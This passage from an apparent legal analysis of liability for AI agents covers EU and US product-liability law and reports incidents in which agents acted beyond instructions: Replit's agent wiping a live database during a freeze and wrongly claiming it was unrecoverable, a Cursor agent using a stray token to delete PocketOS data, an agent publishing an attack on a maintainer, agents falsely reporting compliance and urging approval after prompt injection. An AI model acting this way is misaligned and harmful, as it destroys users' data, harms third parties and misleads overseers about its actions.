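Some of this applies to Ana, who chose her agent and can stop using it. But an employer gets to know an employee's habits, while Ana can't easily find out whether her agent's model breaks rules in 1% of difficult cases or in 90%. Her provider may also replace the model without her noticing, and it has tools she lacks for preventing departures, such as OpenAI's confirmation policy. These are good reasons to make providers bear more of the loss, but they don't show that the store was wrong to treat the order as Ana's.

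The cause of a departure seems more relevant than the overall rate. When an instruction is vague, the agent guesses roughly as a human assistant would, and it is fair to expect the person who wrote the instruction to accept a reasonable guess. When the agent breaks a stated limit, the user has already ruled out the purchase, so the claim that she directed it is much weaker. Planted text weakens that claim further, because someone else chose what the agent would do. Hossen argues that services have treated a logged-in session as evidence that the account holder chose what to approve, and that this inference fails once an agent is in the session.

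To establish the cause, someone would need the record of what the agent read and did, because the agent's own summary is not enough. Lee and colleagues examined the final reports from 178 runs in which an agent had broken a rule under persistence, and in 60 of them the agent claimed to have complied. In Hossen's tests, after the website had blocked the attack, the agent advised the user to approve the access in 49 of 53 summaries. If Ana had followed that advice, the approval would have been her own action.

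## A deleted database and a published attack: incidents in which agents acted against or beyond instructions

None of Ana's toner orders could cost her more than $200, but AI agents have also caused harm that a card refund can't repair. In July 2025, one deleted its user's live company database during a freeze on changes, although the user had forbidden the deletion. In February 2026, another published an article attacking a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. The programmer had no dealings with the person running the agent, so contracts and card rules can't help him. He would need a claim in tort, which usually depends on what somebody knew or whether somebody was careless.

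### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies, was building an app for it with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes software from plain-English requests. Fortune (2025) reported that he had declared a "code and action freeze", and SFist (2025) reported that he had told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. In a video, Lemkin gave the same number while describing another problem, a database of 4,000 invented people, so it's unclear which order he repeated eleven times.

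After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin it had destroyed every version and he could not restore the data. He tried the restore function anyway and it worked, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), which reproduces a report by The Register. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports a loss of about 100 hours of work. But according to SaaStr, 100 hours was the time he had spent before the deletion, so he may have permanently lost less.

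When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent produced text saying it had "panicked". That is weak evidence of the cause, since the agent had just been wrong about the restore. Replit's design explains more, because previews, tests and the live app all shared one database, so an agent with access to the test data could also destroy the real data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", and the company promised compensation. Within days it announced separate databases for development and live use, easier restores, and a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. Replit now gives each published app its own live database. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. On 20 July, Lemkin had posted that nobody could enforce a freeze on such services, and the agent broke his latest one seconds later.

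### When the user is the victim

The user-agent presumption treats an agent's actions as its user's own when outsiders are affected, such as a store that receives an order. It would be absurd to answer Lemkin's complaint against Replit by saying that he deleted his own database, because he had ordered the opposite. But if an executive had suffered because her SaaStr record vanished, she could reasonably have complained to SaaStr, which had given the agent access to her data. SaaStr could then have asked Replit to reimburse it for any compensation it paid her.

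Outsiders did suffer in April 2026, when Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent ran into a login problem while working in a test environment. It came across an access token for Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, in a file unrelated to its task, and used the token to delete a storage volume.

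The deletion also erased the backups. It took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS eventually recovered its data, but its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some customers "literally cannot operate" without the software.

A rental firm that lost a day's bookings had given the agent no instructions and might never have heard of Cursor. It would naturally treat the deletion as PocketOS's doing. How careless PocketOS was is a separate question, and it depends partly on how the agent got access. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says the company let the agent work with access to its live systems, whereas Brinsa says the agent came across the token. If Brinsa is right, PocketOS's mistake would be more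 forgivable, because it left the token in a file rather than giving it to the agent.

A user's own carelessness can also reduce what she recovers from a provider. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide said a restore would reverse database changes, but Lemkin at first believed the agent, which had told him otherwise. SaaStr asks "Our fault?" about the shared database and answers that it never imagined such a design. That seems a fair excuse for a customer of a service aimed at people who can't program.

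Backups that the agent can't reach are probably the most useful precaution. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 4 November 2026 William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. It deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which he recovered only because Dropbox had kept old versions. Cross also describes a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Although the user had told the agent to change only a test copy, it deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds because a Windows feature that links folders connected the copy to the originals.

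### The article about Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language. People download it about 130 million times a month, according to his first post on the incident, as copied by Longterm Wiki. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. Willison (2026) reported that the agent behind the account replied with a link to an article it had written about him. In the article, quoted by 404 Media, the agent accused him of "gatekeeping" and said that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

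The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, later published an apology but left the article up. About a week after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) includes Shambaugh's analysis of the operator's statement.

The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that keeps an agent working over long periods, in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Its main task was to find and fix bugs in scientific projects. The operator also told it to blog often about its work and to document its dealings on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. When the agent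 reported a comment, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The statement, as reproduced, includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator kept it running for six days after the article appeared and did not explain why.

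The agent also worked from a personality file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to champion free speech and "Don't stand down". The file contained no instruction to harm anyone. Its "only real rule" began "Don't be an asshole", so the article arguably broke that rule as well as going beyond the agent's instructions. The agent could edit the file, and the operator could not say when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

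Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75%. His evidence includes 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts produced faster than a person could have researched and written them. He sees a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are one victim's estimates. The operator is unidentified, had reason to play down any involvement, and has not released full activity logs.

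Ars Technica published an article about the affair with quotations an AI had fabricated, then withdrew it, 404 Media reported. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

### Was the operator careless?

Saying "the user did it" sounds more natural here than in Lemkin's case, because the operator set the agent up, gave it a blog and let it post without review, and no other person had asked it to write about matplotlib. But attributing the article to the operator would not by itself make the operator liable.

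To prove negligence, Shambaugh would have to show that the operator owed him reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused foreseeable harm. The best evidence of carelessness is that the operator gave the agent a blog, told it not to ask, and did not review its work. Running the agent on an isolated machine to protect the operator's own data also counts against the operator. Someone who foresaw that the agent might leak private files could also have foreseen that it might write something damaging about another person.

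The operator was partly at fault whoever wrote the combative lines. Either the operator wrote them, which made the setup careless, or the agent added them and the operator failed to notice, although the file contained an instruction for the agent to report any change.

The operator could reply that nobody had seen an attack like this before, and Shambaugh calls it the first of its kind. But Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about. They also argue that, because of published incidents, deployers ought to know that agents can take unauthorized and irreversible actions. The second argument is stronger now than it was in February, and an operator who repeated the experiment today would have little excuse.

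Another obstacle is that American negligence law developed mainly around physical injury and property damage, and courts usually handle complaints about reputation under defamation law, which has its own requirements.

### What defamation requires

Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to others, that damages someone's reputation. The accusation of "gatekeeping" is probably an opinion, and Shambaugh did close the proposal. He says the agent's posts contained obvious factual errors, but he would need to show that at least one of them harmed his reputation.

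Shambaugh would also have to prove fault. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Shambaugh seems closer to a private person, although a defendant could argue that the maintainer of such widely used software is a public figure in disputes about it.

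If Shambaugh had to prove actual malice, he would probably lose unless a court treated the operator's decision never to read the article as reckless in itself. The operator could hardly have known that an unread article was false. If the operator had employed a human blogger to write it, Shambaugh could cite the blogger's malice and seek damages from the employer. An agent has no state of mind that a court is used to examining, so the same words could defame him without anyone having the required fault.

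### Ayres and Balkin on agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that many laws make liability depend on intention, and that current AI programs don't have intentions as people do. If nothing changed, using AI could therefore become a way to avoid liability. The paper aims to close this gap.

The two Yale law professors think the law already has the tools, because it often deals with companies, which have no single mind, and with people whose thoughts nobody can prove. It can ascribe an intention, as when it presumes that people intend the near-certain results of their actions, or it can judge conduct by an objective standard such as reasonable care. The professors would presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, and would hold the people who design, maintain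 and use the programs to objective standards.

They next argue that machines shouldn't get the protection that human speakers get. Courts require actual malice because people who fear lawsuits might keep quiet about things that are true or worth debating. A program has no liberty to lose and doesn't censor itself out of fear. Readers' right to receive ideas doesn't change this, since it doesn't protect a malicious human speaker either.

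Throughout, the responsible party is a person or a company. Ayres and Balkin would not let people lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. Their rule would remove an advantage that the ordinary law of tools might give users of AI agents over employers of human ones. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US consumer protection agency (the Federal Trade Commission), also refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa.

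For defamation, they compare a badly designed language model to a defective product. A person who publishes a model's output is still subject to the ordinary rules, but must take reasonable care in writing prompts and checking the result. If she prompts a model to produce damaging material about a public figure, whether true or not, they would treat that as actual malice.

MJ Rathbun's operator did neither of these things. The essay doesn't directly discuss an agent that chooses a target and publishes on its own, but the case still falls under its general principle that a person can be liable for negligently using a program without proper training and control. A court could ask whether a reasonable operator would have reviewed articles about named people before the agent published them.

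One objection to a negligence standard is that operators have free speech rights, and the standard might discourage them from using AI to write about politicians. But under the proposed approach, an operator who reads an article about a public figure and decides to publish it seems to keep the protection of the actual malice standard. An operator who lets a machine publish an article unread would face the stricter test of reasonable care, which gives operators a good reason to read articles first.

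In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) question whether intention is so hard to attribute to an AI system. Citing experiments in which agents kept pursuing goals and formed strategies, they propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. Shambaugh's case has some of those features, because the agent researched him and wrote about him after he refused its code. But attributing malice to an operator who had none could be harsher than asking whether the operator took reasonable care.

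Ayres and Balkin do not choose a single standard of liability. They mention negligence, strict liability (liability without fault) and, for those who manage other people's affairs, the highest level of care. The choice could decide the case, since a careful operator would be liable under strict liability but not under negligence.

### Kolt's warning about control

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) identifies a danger in applying agency law to the operator without adjustment. An employer controls how its employees work and is liable for their carelessness, but a business usually isn't liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor, who promises a result and chooses how to reach it. The claim against whoever assigned the work therefore gets weaker as the worker gets more freedom.

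Applied to AI agents, this rule would reward operators for not supervising them. An operator who reviewed every post would look like an employer, while one who wrote "you respond, dont ask me" would look like a contractor's client. The philosopher Matthew Oliver makes this point, and Kolt quotes his warning of "dangerous perverse incentives".

Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and while he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship (Yao, 2026). *Acting with AI* compares a user who sets only a goal to someone who hires a contractor. Yao would not automatically hold the user liable for how the agent pursues that goal, and would often hold responsible the company that let the agent make large commitments without asking.

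That seems fair to Heyneman, who had no reason to expect a sponsorship, but it would be too generous to MJ Rathbun's operator, who had deliberately switched off the agent's questions. Yao recognises this difference and would base the operator's liability on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warnings. Choosing an autonomous mode can increase the user's share of the fault, but a user who lets an agent send replies hasn't given it permission to invent damaging facts about people.

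Kolt would replace the question of control with two others: who could have prevented the harm, and who has the resources to repair it? A court would look at each party's information about the agent, its power to change the agent's design or operation, and its money. For the article, the first question points strongly to the operator, who could have asked for drafts or turned the agent off, while each model company saw only part of the work. The second question may point to those companies, because they have more money. Kolt's test doesn't settle what to do when the answers differ.

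### Negligent supervision and strict liability

Agency law already partly addresses Kolt's warning, as Kolt accepts. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for harm caused by her own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) calls this primary liability because it rests on the principal's own failure rather than the agent's. An operator who supervises less is therefore more exposed to such a claim. The perverse incentive to supervise less remains only where the claim depends on control or on what the operator knew.

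The table applies four rules to the operator, assuming that the article contained a damaging falsehood.

| Rule | What Shambaugh would have to show | Does supervising less help the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| An employer's liability for employees, applied by analogy | The operator controlled how the agent worked | Yes |
| Actual malice, if he is a public figure | The operator knew the claim was false or was reckless about it | Usually |
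| Negligent supervision | A reasonable operator would have reviewed or stopped the agent | No |
| Strict liability | The operator's agent caused the harm | No |

Supervision has limits, though. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on identifying AI agents, argues that principals can't practicably check every decision, because such close surveillance would cancel out the benefit of having an agent. Kolt (2026), in the article's published version, also doubts that monitoring can keep up with agents that act at great speed and scale. These are good reasons not to demand that a user watch every click, but weaker reasons not to check the few steps that can seriously hurt someone, such as publishing an article about a named person or deleting a live database.

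Strict liability would avoid arguments about how much supervision is enough. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests a law modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous species liable for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. A user who knew an agent was dangerous and lost control of it would likewise be liable. The paper concedes that if agents misbehave only randomly and rarely, users may not know that theirs are dangerous. Many could truthfully say they didn't know, because measured rates of serious departures from instructions in ordinary work are low.

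It would also be odd to apply the same strict liability to Ana's shopping agent as to an escaped tiger. A legislature could limit the rule to agents that publish or make irreversible changes without review. Blycha and colleagues add that strict liability could discourage people from using agents unless they can manage and insure the risk.

An American legislature that wanted to make users strictly liable for an article like this one would face another barrier. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not hold publishers liable for defamation without fault. A dispute over AI contributors to widely used software is plausibly a public matter, so negligence may be the strictest standard available. Strict liability for users would not have helped Lemkin either, because he was the user. He needed a claim against Replit, perhaps for a defective product.

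All these rules also work only if someone can find the defendant. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that the problem with AI agents is enforcement more than legal status, because sometimes no identifiable human is behind them. MJ Rathbun's operator is still anonymous. Shambaugh found a few clues to the person's location but did not publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

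## The EU Product Liability Directive and California's AB 316: when the maker answers instead

Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by its defective products. If a toaster sets fire to a kitchen, a court considers whether the toaster was defective, not whether the fire was the owner's own act because she pressed the lever. A court can treat an AI agent the same way without giving up the user-agent presumption. It can accept that Ana's agent acted for her and still make the provider pay for the damage.

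The European Union has extended this kind of liability to commercial software, including AI. California has taken a smaller step with AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy but leaves open which of them should pay.

### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), officially Directive 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. (The original text read "after 9 December", but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports a correction that moved the start one day earlier.) The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

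Software is a product under the Directive whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, a difference that could still matter under *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Information is not a product, however, so the Directive doesn't cover the contents of an e-book. A chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares looks more like information than an agent's wrong click does, so it may be harder to bring under the Directive.

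Volunteers who publish free, open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt from the directive. If a company builds their code into an agent that it sells, the company is liable for defects in that code. An agent that costs nothing can still be commercial, for example if users pay with personal data that the company uses for its own purposes.

An injured person can claim from:

- the manufacturer, which includes a company that puts its own brand on an agent somebody else built
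- the maker of a defective component, which would probably include the company behind the agent's model
- the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, or a fulfilment company if there is neither
- a distributor, and sometimes an online marketplace, that fails to identify one of these companies within a month of her request

If several of them are liable, she can seek the full amount from any one of them, and they then divide the cost among themselves. An ordinary user such as Ana is not on the list. Ana's provider can't use its terms of service to limit what it owes an injured person under the Directive.

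### When an agent is unsafe

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns safety, not usefulness, so an agent that is merely bad at finding cheap toner isn't defective.

Under the directive, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. The European Parliament and Council wrote in a recital, an explanatory paragraph before the articles, that if a company builds a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour", the company still has to answer for any harm that results. UETA's drafters had left the problem of unpredictable systems for courts to resolve later.

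A provider also can't make an unsafe agent safe by warning people that AI makes mistakes. Under UNCITRAL's model law, by contrast, the user's position could be weaker if agents are commonly known to be unreliable.

A security weakness can also be a defect, and the manufacturer's liability is not reduced because an outsider exploited it. This suits prompt injection well. A court would ask how much resistance to planted text people are entitled to expect, rather than who "initiated" the payment, which is what Ana has to argue about under the card rules. The expected level of resistance is still difficult to settle, because no provider has made an agent that resists every attack.

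Under the old law, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the product left the factory. Under the new directive, a manufacturer remains in control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, so it can't use that defence if the defect came from its own software updates or from its failure to supply an update that safety required. If Ana's provider replaces her agent's model overnight and the new one starts deleting files, the provider can't defend itself by saying the agent was fine when she signed up.

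But a company doesn't make its earlier product defective just by releasing a better one. OpenAI's finding that Astra makes fewer unauthorized transactions than Sol would not, by itself, prove that Sol was defective.

Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that agents already on the market stay under the old law until someone substantially modifies them. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. Replacing an agent's underlying model could easily meet both conditions.

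### Getting at the evidence

Article 9 could help Ana get the records that her provider probably holds. A claimant who shows that her claim is plausible can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the company to present the evidence in a form she can understand, even if that means compiling new documents, but it must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.

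Article 10 adds several presumptions. The court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, which can include a legal duty to keep logs
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, such as a glass bottle exploding

Once the claimant establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind typically follows from it. If she still faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or the causal link because the technology is complex, she has to show only that it is likely, and the court then presumes it. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

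A company can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge available while the company controlled the product. AI companies will find this hard to argue for failures described in their own safety reports.

### The photographs and the toner

Suppose Ana lives in Germany and asks her agent to free up space on her laptop. The agent removes some old installers and then permanently erases eleven years of family photos.

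The loss counts because the Directive covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. People are surely entitled to expect that an agent won't permanently erase family photographs without asking, so a court could find a defect, perhaps even an obvious malfunction. The provider might answer that Ana invited deletion by asking the agent to free up space. A court can reduce her compensation if her fault contributed to the damage, but manufacturers also have to allow for foreseeable inattention.

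The provider might argue from the user-agent presumption that the deletion was Ana's own act, and therefore her own fault. Accepting this argument would defeat the purpose of the law, because any maker of a defective tool could make it. Article 13 counts the fault of a person for whom the claimant is responsible, but Ana's agent isn't a person.

If some of the photographs belonged to Ana's sister, she could claim too, and the provider couldn't reduce the sister's compensation by blaming Ana's vague instruction. Ana is a third party to her sister's claim, and the fault of third parties doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability.

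The compensation could be small. If Ana can download the photographs again for free, she may have lost nothing that the Directive compensates. If a specialist recovers them for €900, the provider owes her €900. If they are permanently lost, national law determines how to value them and whether she gets anything for their sentimental value. She might therefore receive less if the photographs are permanently lost than if a specialist can recover them.

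Whether Ana's agent signed her up for unwanted toner cartridges or bought the $140 double pack, she has lost only money. Under the recitals, "pure economic loss" does not by itself trigger liability, so she would get nothing under the Directive even if she could prove that the agent was dangerously defective. By contrast, she can recover the €900 because she spent it to repair a type of damage that the Directive covers.

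ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling agents under their own brand are strictly liable for harm to people, but not for lost money. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which makes the customer bear losses caused by an AI agent.

Several other cases would also fall outside the Directive if they happened in the EU.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The $200 gift card bought because of planted text | No | The loss is purely financial |
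| A company's live database, as at Replit or PocketOS | No | Only human beings can be injured persons, and business data doesn't count |
| A law professor's lecture notes | No | He used them for work |
| A laptop used both at work and at home | Yes | Only property used exclusively for work is excluded |
| A volunteer programmer's reputation | No | Harm to him would count only if it was a medically recognised injury |

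The Directive treats mixed use a little oddly. If an agent wrecks a laptop that Ana uses for both work and family life, she can claim for the laptop but not for files on it that she used for both. The legislators excluded such files to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits over professional data.

The Directive leaves other claims intact, so if Ana lived in the EU, she could still sue over the toner for breach of contract or under national rules on fault. But she wouldn't have the Directive's help with evidence, and the Directive doesn't cover the loss that agents most obviously risk causing a shopper.

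### Late national laws and a withdrawn directive

EU member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass the directive into national law. By late summer only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so, according to Reed Smith. Twelve other countries had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany then met the deadline. The Bundestag had scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and it passed the law that month, according to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria was late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that the government had still not submitted a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

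The delay matters because one private party generally can't sue another under a directive alone. If Ana lived in Vienna, she might have to rely on the old Austrian law, which judges should interpret in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows.

National laws implementing the Directive must provide the same level of protection, with a few exceptions. Finland, for example, will keep denying manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have also drafted tests that would make it easier for claimants in complex cases to benefit from the presumption, but Reed Smith doubts that the Directive permits this.

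In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI under national law. Those claims can cover kinds of loss that product liability leaves out. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

In October 2026 the European Parliament argued over whether to bring it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the Act mostly sets duties that regulators enforce, so it doesn't get someone like Ana her money back.

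Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, wants a new liability law to also cover testing and development. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, connects such calls to recent incidents with AI agents, including some before commercial release. Under the product directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so the directive may not cover damage an agent does during a company's own tests. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, a claim by Hugging Face would also have failed because only individuals can claim under the directive.

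### California removes one excuse

AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code. It applies when a plaintiff alleges that AI harmed her and sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" it. That defendant may not argue in defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

California legislators acted even though the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of this argument succeeding and cited Air Canada's failed attempt. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, fearing that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even if it helped to show what caused the harm. The Senate amended the text on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences remained, according to the California Legislature's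 *AB 316* (2025).

As enacted, AB 316 lets a defendant use any other affirmative defence. The defendant can also offer evidence that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was at fault. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of her claim.

Suppose a car rental firm sued in California over a deletion like the one at PocketOS. PocketOS could blame Cursor for building an agent that used an access token it came across, and Cursor could blame PocketOS for leaving the token in a file. Neither could argue that nobody was responsible because the agent acted alone.

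AB 316 covers users, deployers and providers in the same words, so a court still has to decide who was careless or whose product was defective. The statute stops each defendant from using the agent's independence as a complete defense, but it doesn't attribute the agent's act to anyone.

The foreseeability defence may let defendants reuse some of that argument. MJ Rathbun's operator could not rely solely on telling a California court that the agent wrote its article autonomously, but could use the same facts to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The foreseeability argument gets weaker with each published incident, while the autonomy argument would get stronger as agents improve.

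AB 316 helps Ana only a little with her toner. If she sues her provider in California, the provider can't use the agent's autonomy as a defense, but she still needs legal grounds for her claim. Under the economic loss rule, American courts generally reject product liability claims for purely financial loss. She would have to rely on the contract that the provider wrote.

### A federal bill that favours the deployer

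The AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*) would divide the responsibility more clearly. Senator Dick Durbin introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

Under the bill, a developer would be liable for harm caused by:

- careless design
- a careless failure to give adequate instructions or warnings
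- a broken express promise about the product
- a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken all possible care

A deployer would normally be liable in the same way as the developer only if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. A business would therefore not be liable under the developer's rules merely for licensing an AI system and using it as its developer intended.

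This is close to the reverse of the user-agent presumption, which attributes a tool's acts to the user because the user chose to use it. Under the bill, that choice would not be enough to make a deployer liable. State law could still give injured people stronger protection.

If the developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place and could then try to recover the money from the developer. An injured person would still have someone to sue, and businesses would have a reason to avoid agents from companies that might disappear. Developers also couldn't use contract terms to limit this liability unreasonably.

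### Whether AI software is a product in America

The bill would define an AI system as a product. American courts have not settled whether it is one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

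In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court considered an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial. A mother sued after a released man allegedly killed her son. The court held that the algorithm was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it was neither tangible nor sold commercially.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* reached the opposite result in May 2025. A Florida mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. Judge Anne Conway let the mother's product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expression within it. This early ruling did not decide whether the company was liable.

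Conway's distinction should help people whose AI agents do damage. When an agent erases photographs, the complaint is about what the software did to a disk, and a court doesn't need to treat the deletion as speech. MJ Rathbun's article is a harder case because its words caused all of the harm.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects plaintiffs to argue that agents lacked guardrails, did not require human approval for high-stakes actions, or had not been tested against foreseeable misuse. Florida's attorney general has already made a design argument against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT is addictive and unreliable and lacks meaningful safeguards.

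### A defect in something that varies

American courts usually sort product defects into three types. A cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect because it differs from the bottle its maker meant to produce. A design defect affects every bottle of that model, and the plaintiff often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn people about a risk.

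An AI agent doesn't fit this scheme easily. Given the same instruction twice, it may keep Ana's photographs the first time and erase them the second. The second attempt is hard to treat as the cracked bottle, because both attempts came from the same model and the provider never specified a single correct sequence of clicks to compare them against.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven in Belgium argues that tort law needs only targeted changes to deal with AI, and that courts should treat flawed or substandard training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help American plaintiffs considerably, because a manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect no matter how careful it was, and the plaintiff doesn't have to propose a better design.

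The idea works well when something contaminates the training data. Suppose a provider tries to filter out examples of agents that wipe disks to save space, but the filter fails. The trained model then differs from the one the provider intended, much as a bridge differs from its design when the builder receives bad steel.

The idea of a manufacturing defect fits ordinary training data less well. A crack affects one bottle, but flawed data affects every copy of the model, which looks more like a design defect. There is also no agreed specification for good data. A model learns from huge amounts of text, much of it wrong or unpleasant, and a provider may include some of this bad text so that the model can recognise it. If a court called all such text substandard, every model would be defective. If it compared the data only with the provider's own standard, a provider could protect itself by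 setting a low standard.

Proving causation would be hard too, since nobody can easily trace one deletion to particular examples in the training data. Herbosch replies that medical malpractice law already handles similar problems. A patient can win by showing that proper care would probably have prevented the injury, without tracing every biological step. Ana's expert could likewise retrain a model on better data and compare how often each version deletes the wrong files. But retraining a large model would cost far more than her photographs are worth, so she would need something like the European presumptions.

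Some failures, such as the Replit deletion and prompt injection, depend heavily on how the system around the model is built. Cleaner data might reduce them, but the more obvious remedy is to change that system.

That makes design defect the more promising claim in many cases, because the court can look at the risk across all uses instead of explaining one choice. Suppose an agent that cleans up disks erases something valuable once in every 20,000 jobs, with an average loss of €1,000. The expected loss is €1,000 ÷ 20,000, or 5 cents a job. A confirmation screen that prevents four fifths of these losses saves 4 cents a job. If it takes five seconds of the user's time, which she values at €14.40 an hour, it costs her 2 cents, so it is worth having.

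Keeping deleted files for 30 days could prevent most of the same losses without interrupting her. A provider that offered neither would have trouble defending its design. OpenAI's test of its confirmation policy is real evidence of this sort, because the policy reduced unauthorized transactions without a change to the model.

An agent will still make some harmful choices after its provider has taken every reasonable precaution. If Ana could not identify a safer alternative design, she would probably lose a design claim in America and bear the loss herself. In Europe she could still cite the recital about unexpected behaviour and argue that people are entitled to expect better. The provider would answer that nobody is entitled to expect software that never makes a mistake. Courts have not yet decided how many mistakes make software defective.

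## The AI AGENT Act: treating the agent as the user only if it is loyal

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed rules that would apply before an AI agent starts work, whereas product liability law applies after it has done damage. His AI AGENT Act would require large platforms to admit a user's agent on the same terms as the user. In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the agent would have to serve the user's interests.

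### What the bill would require

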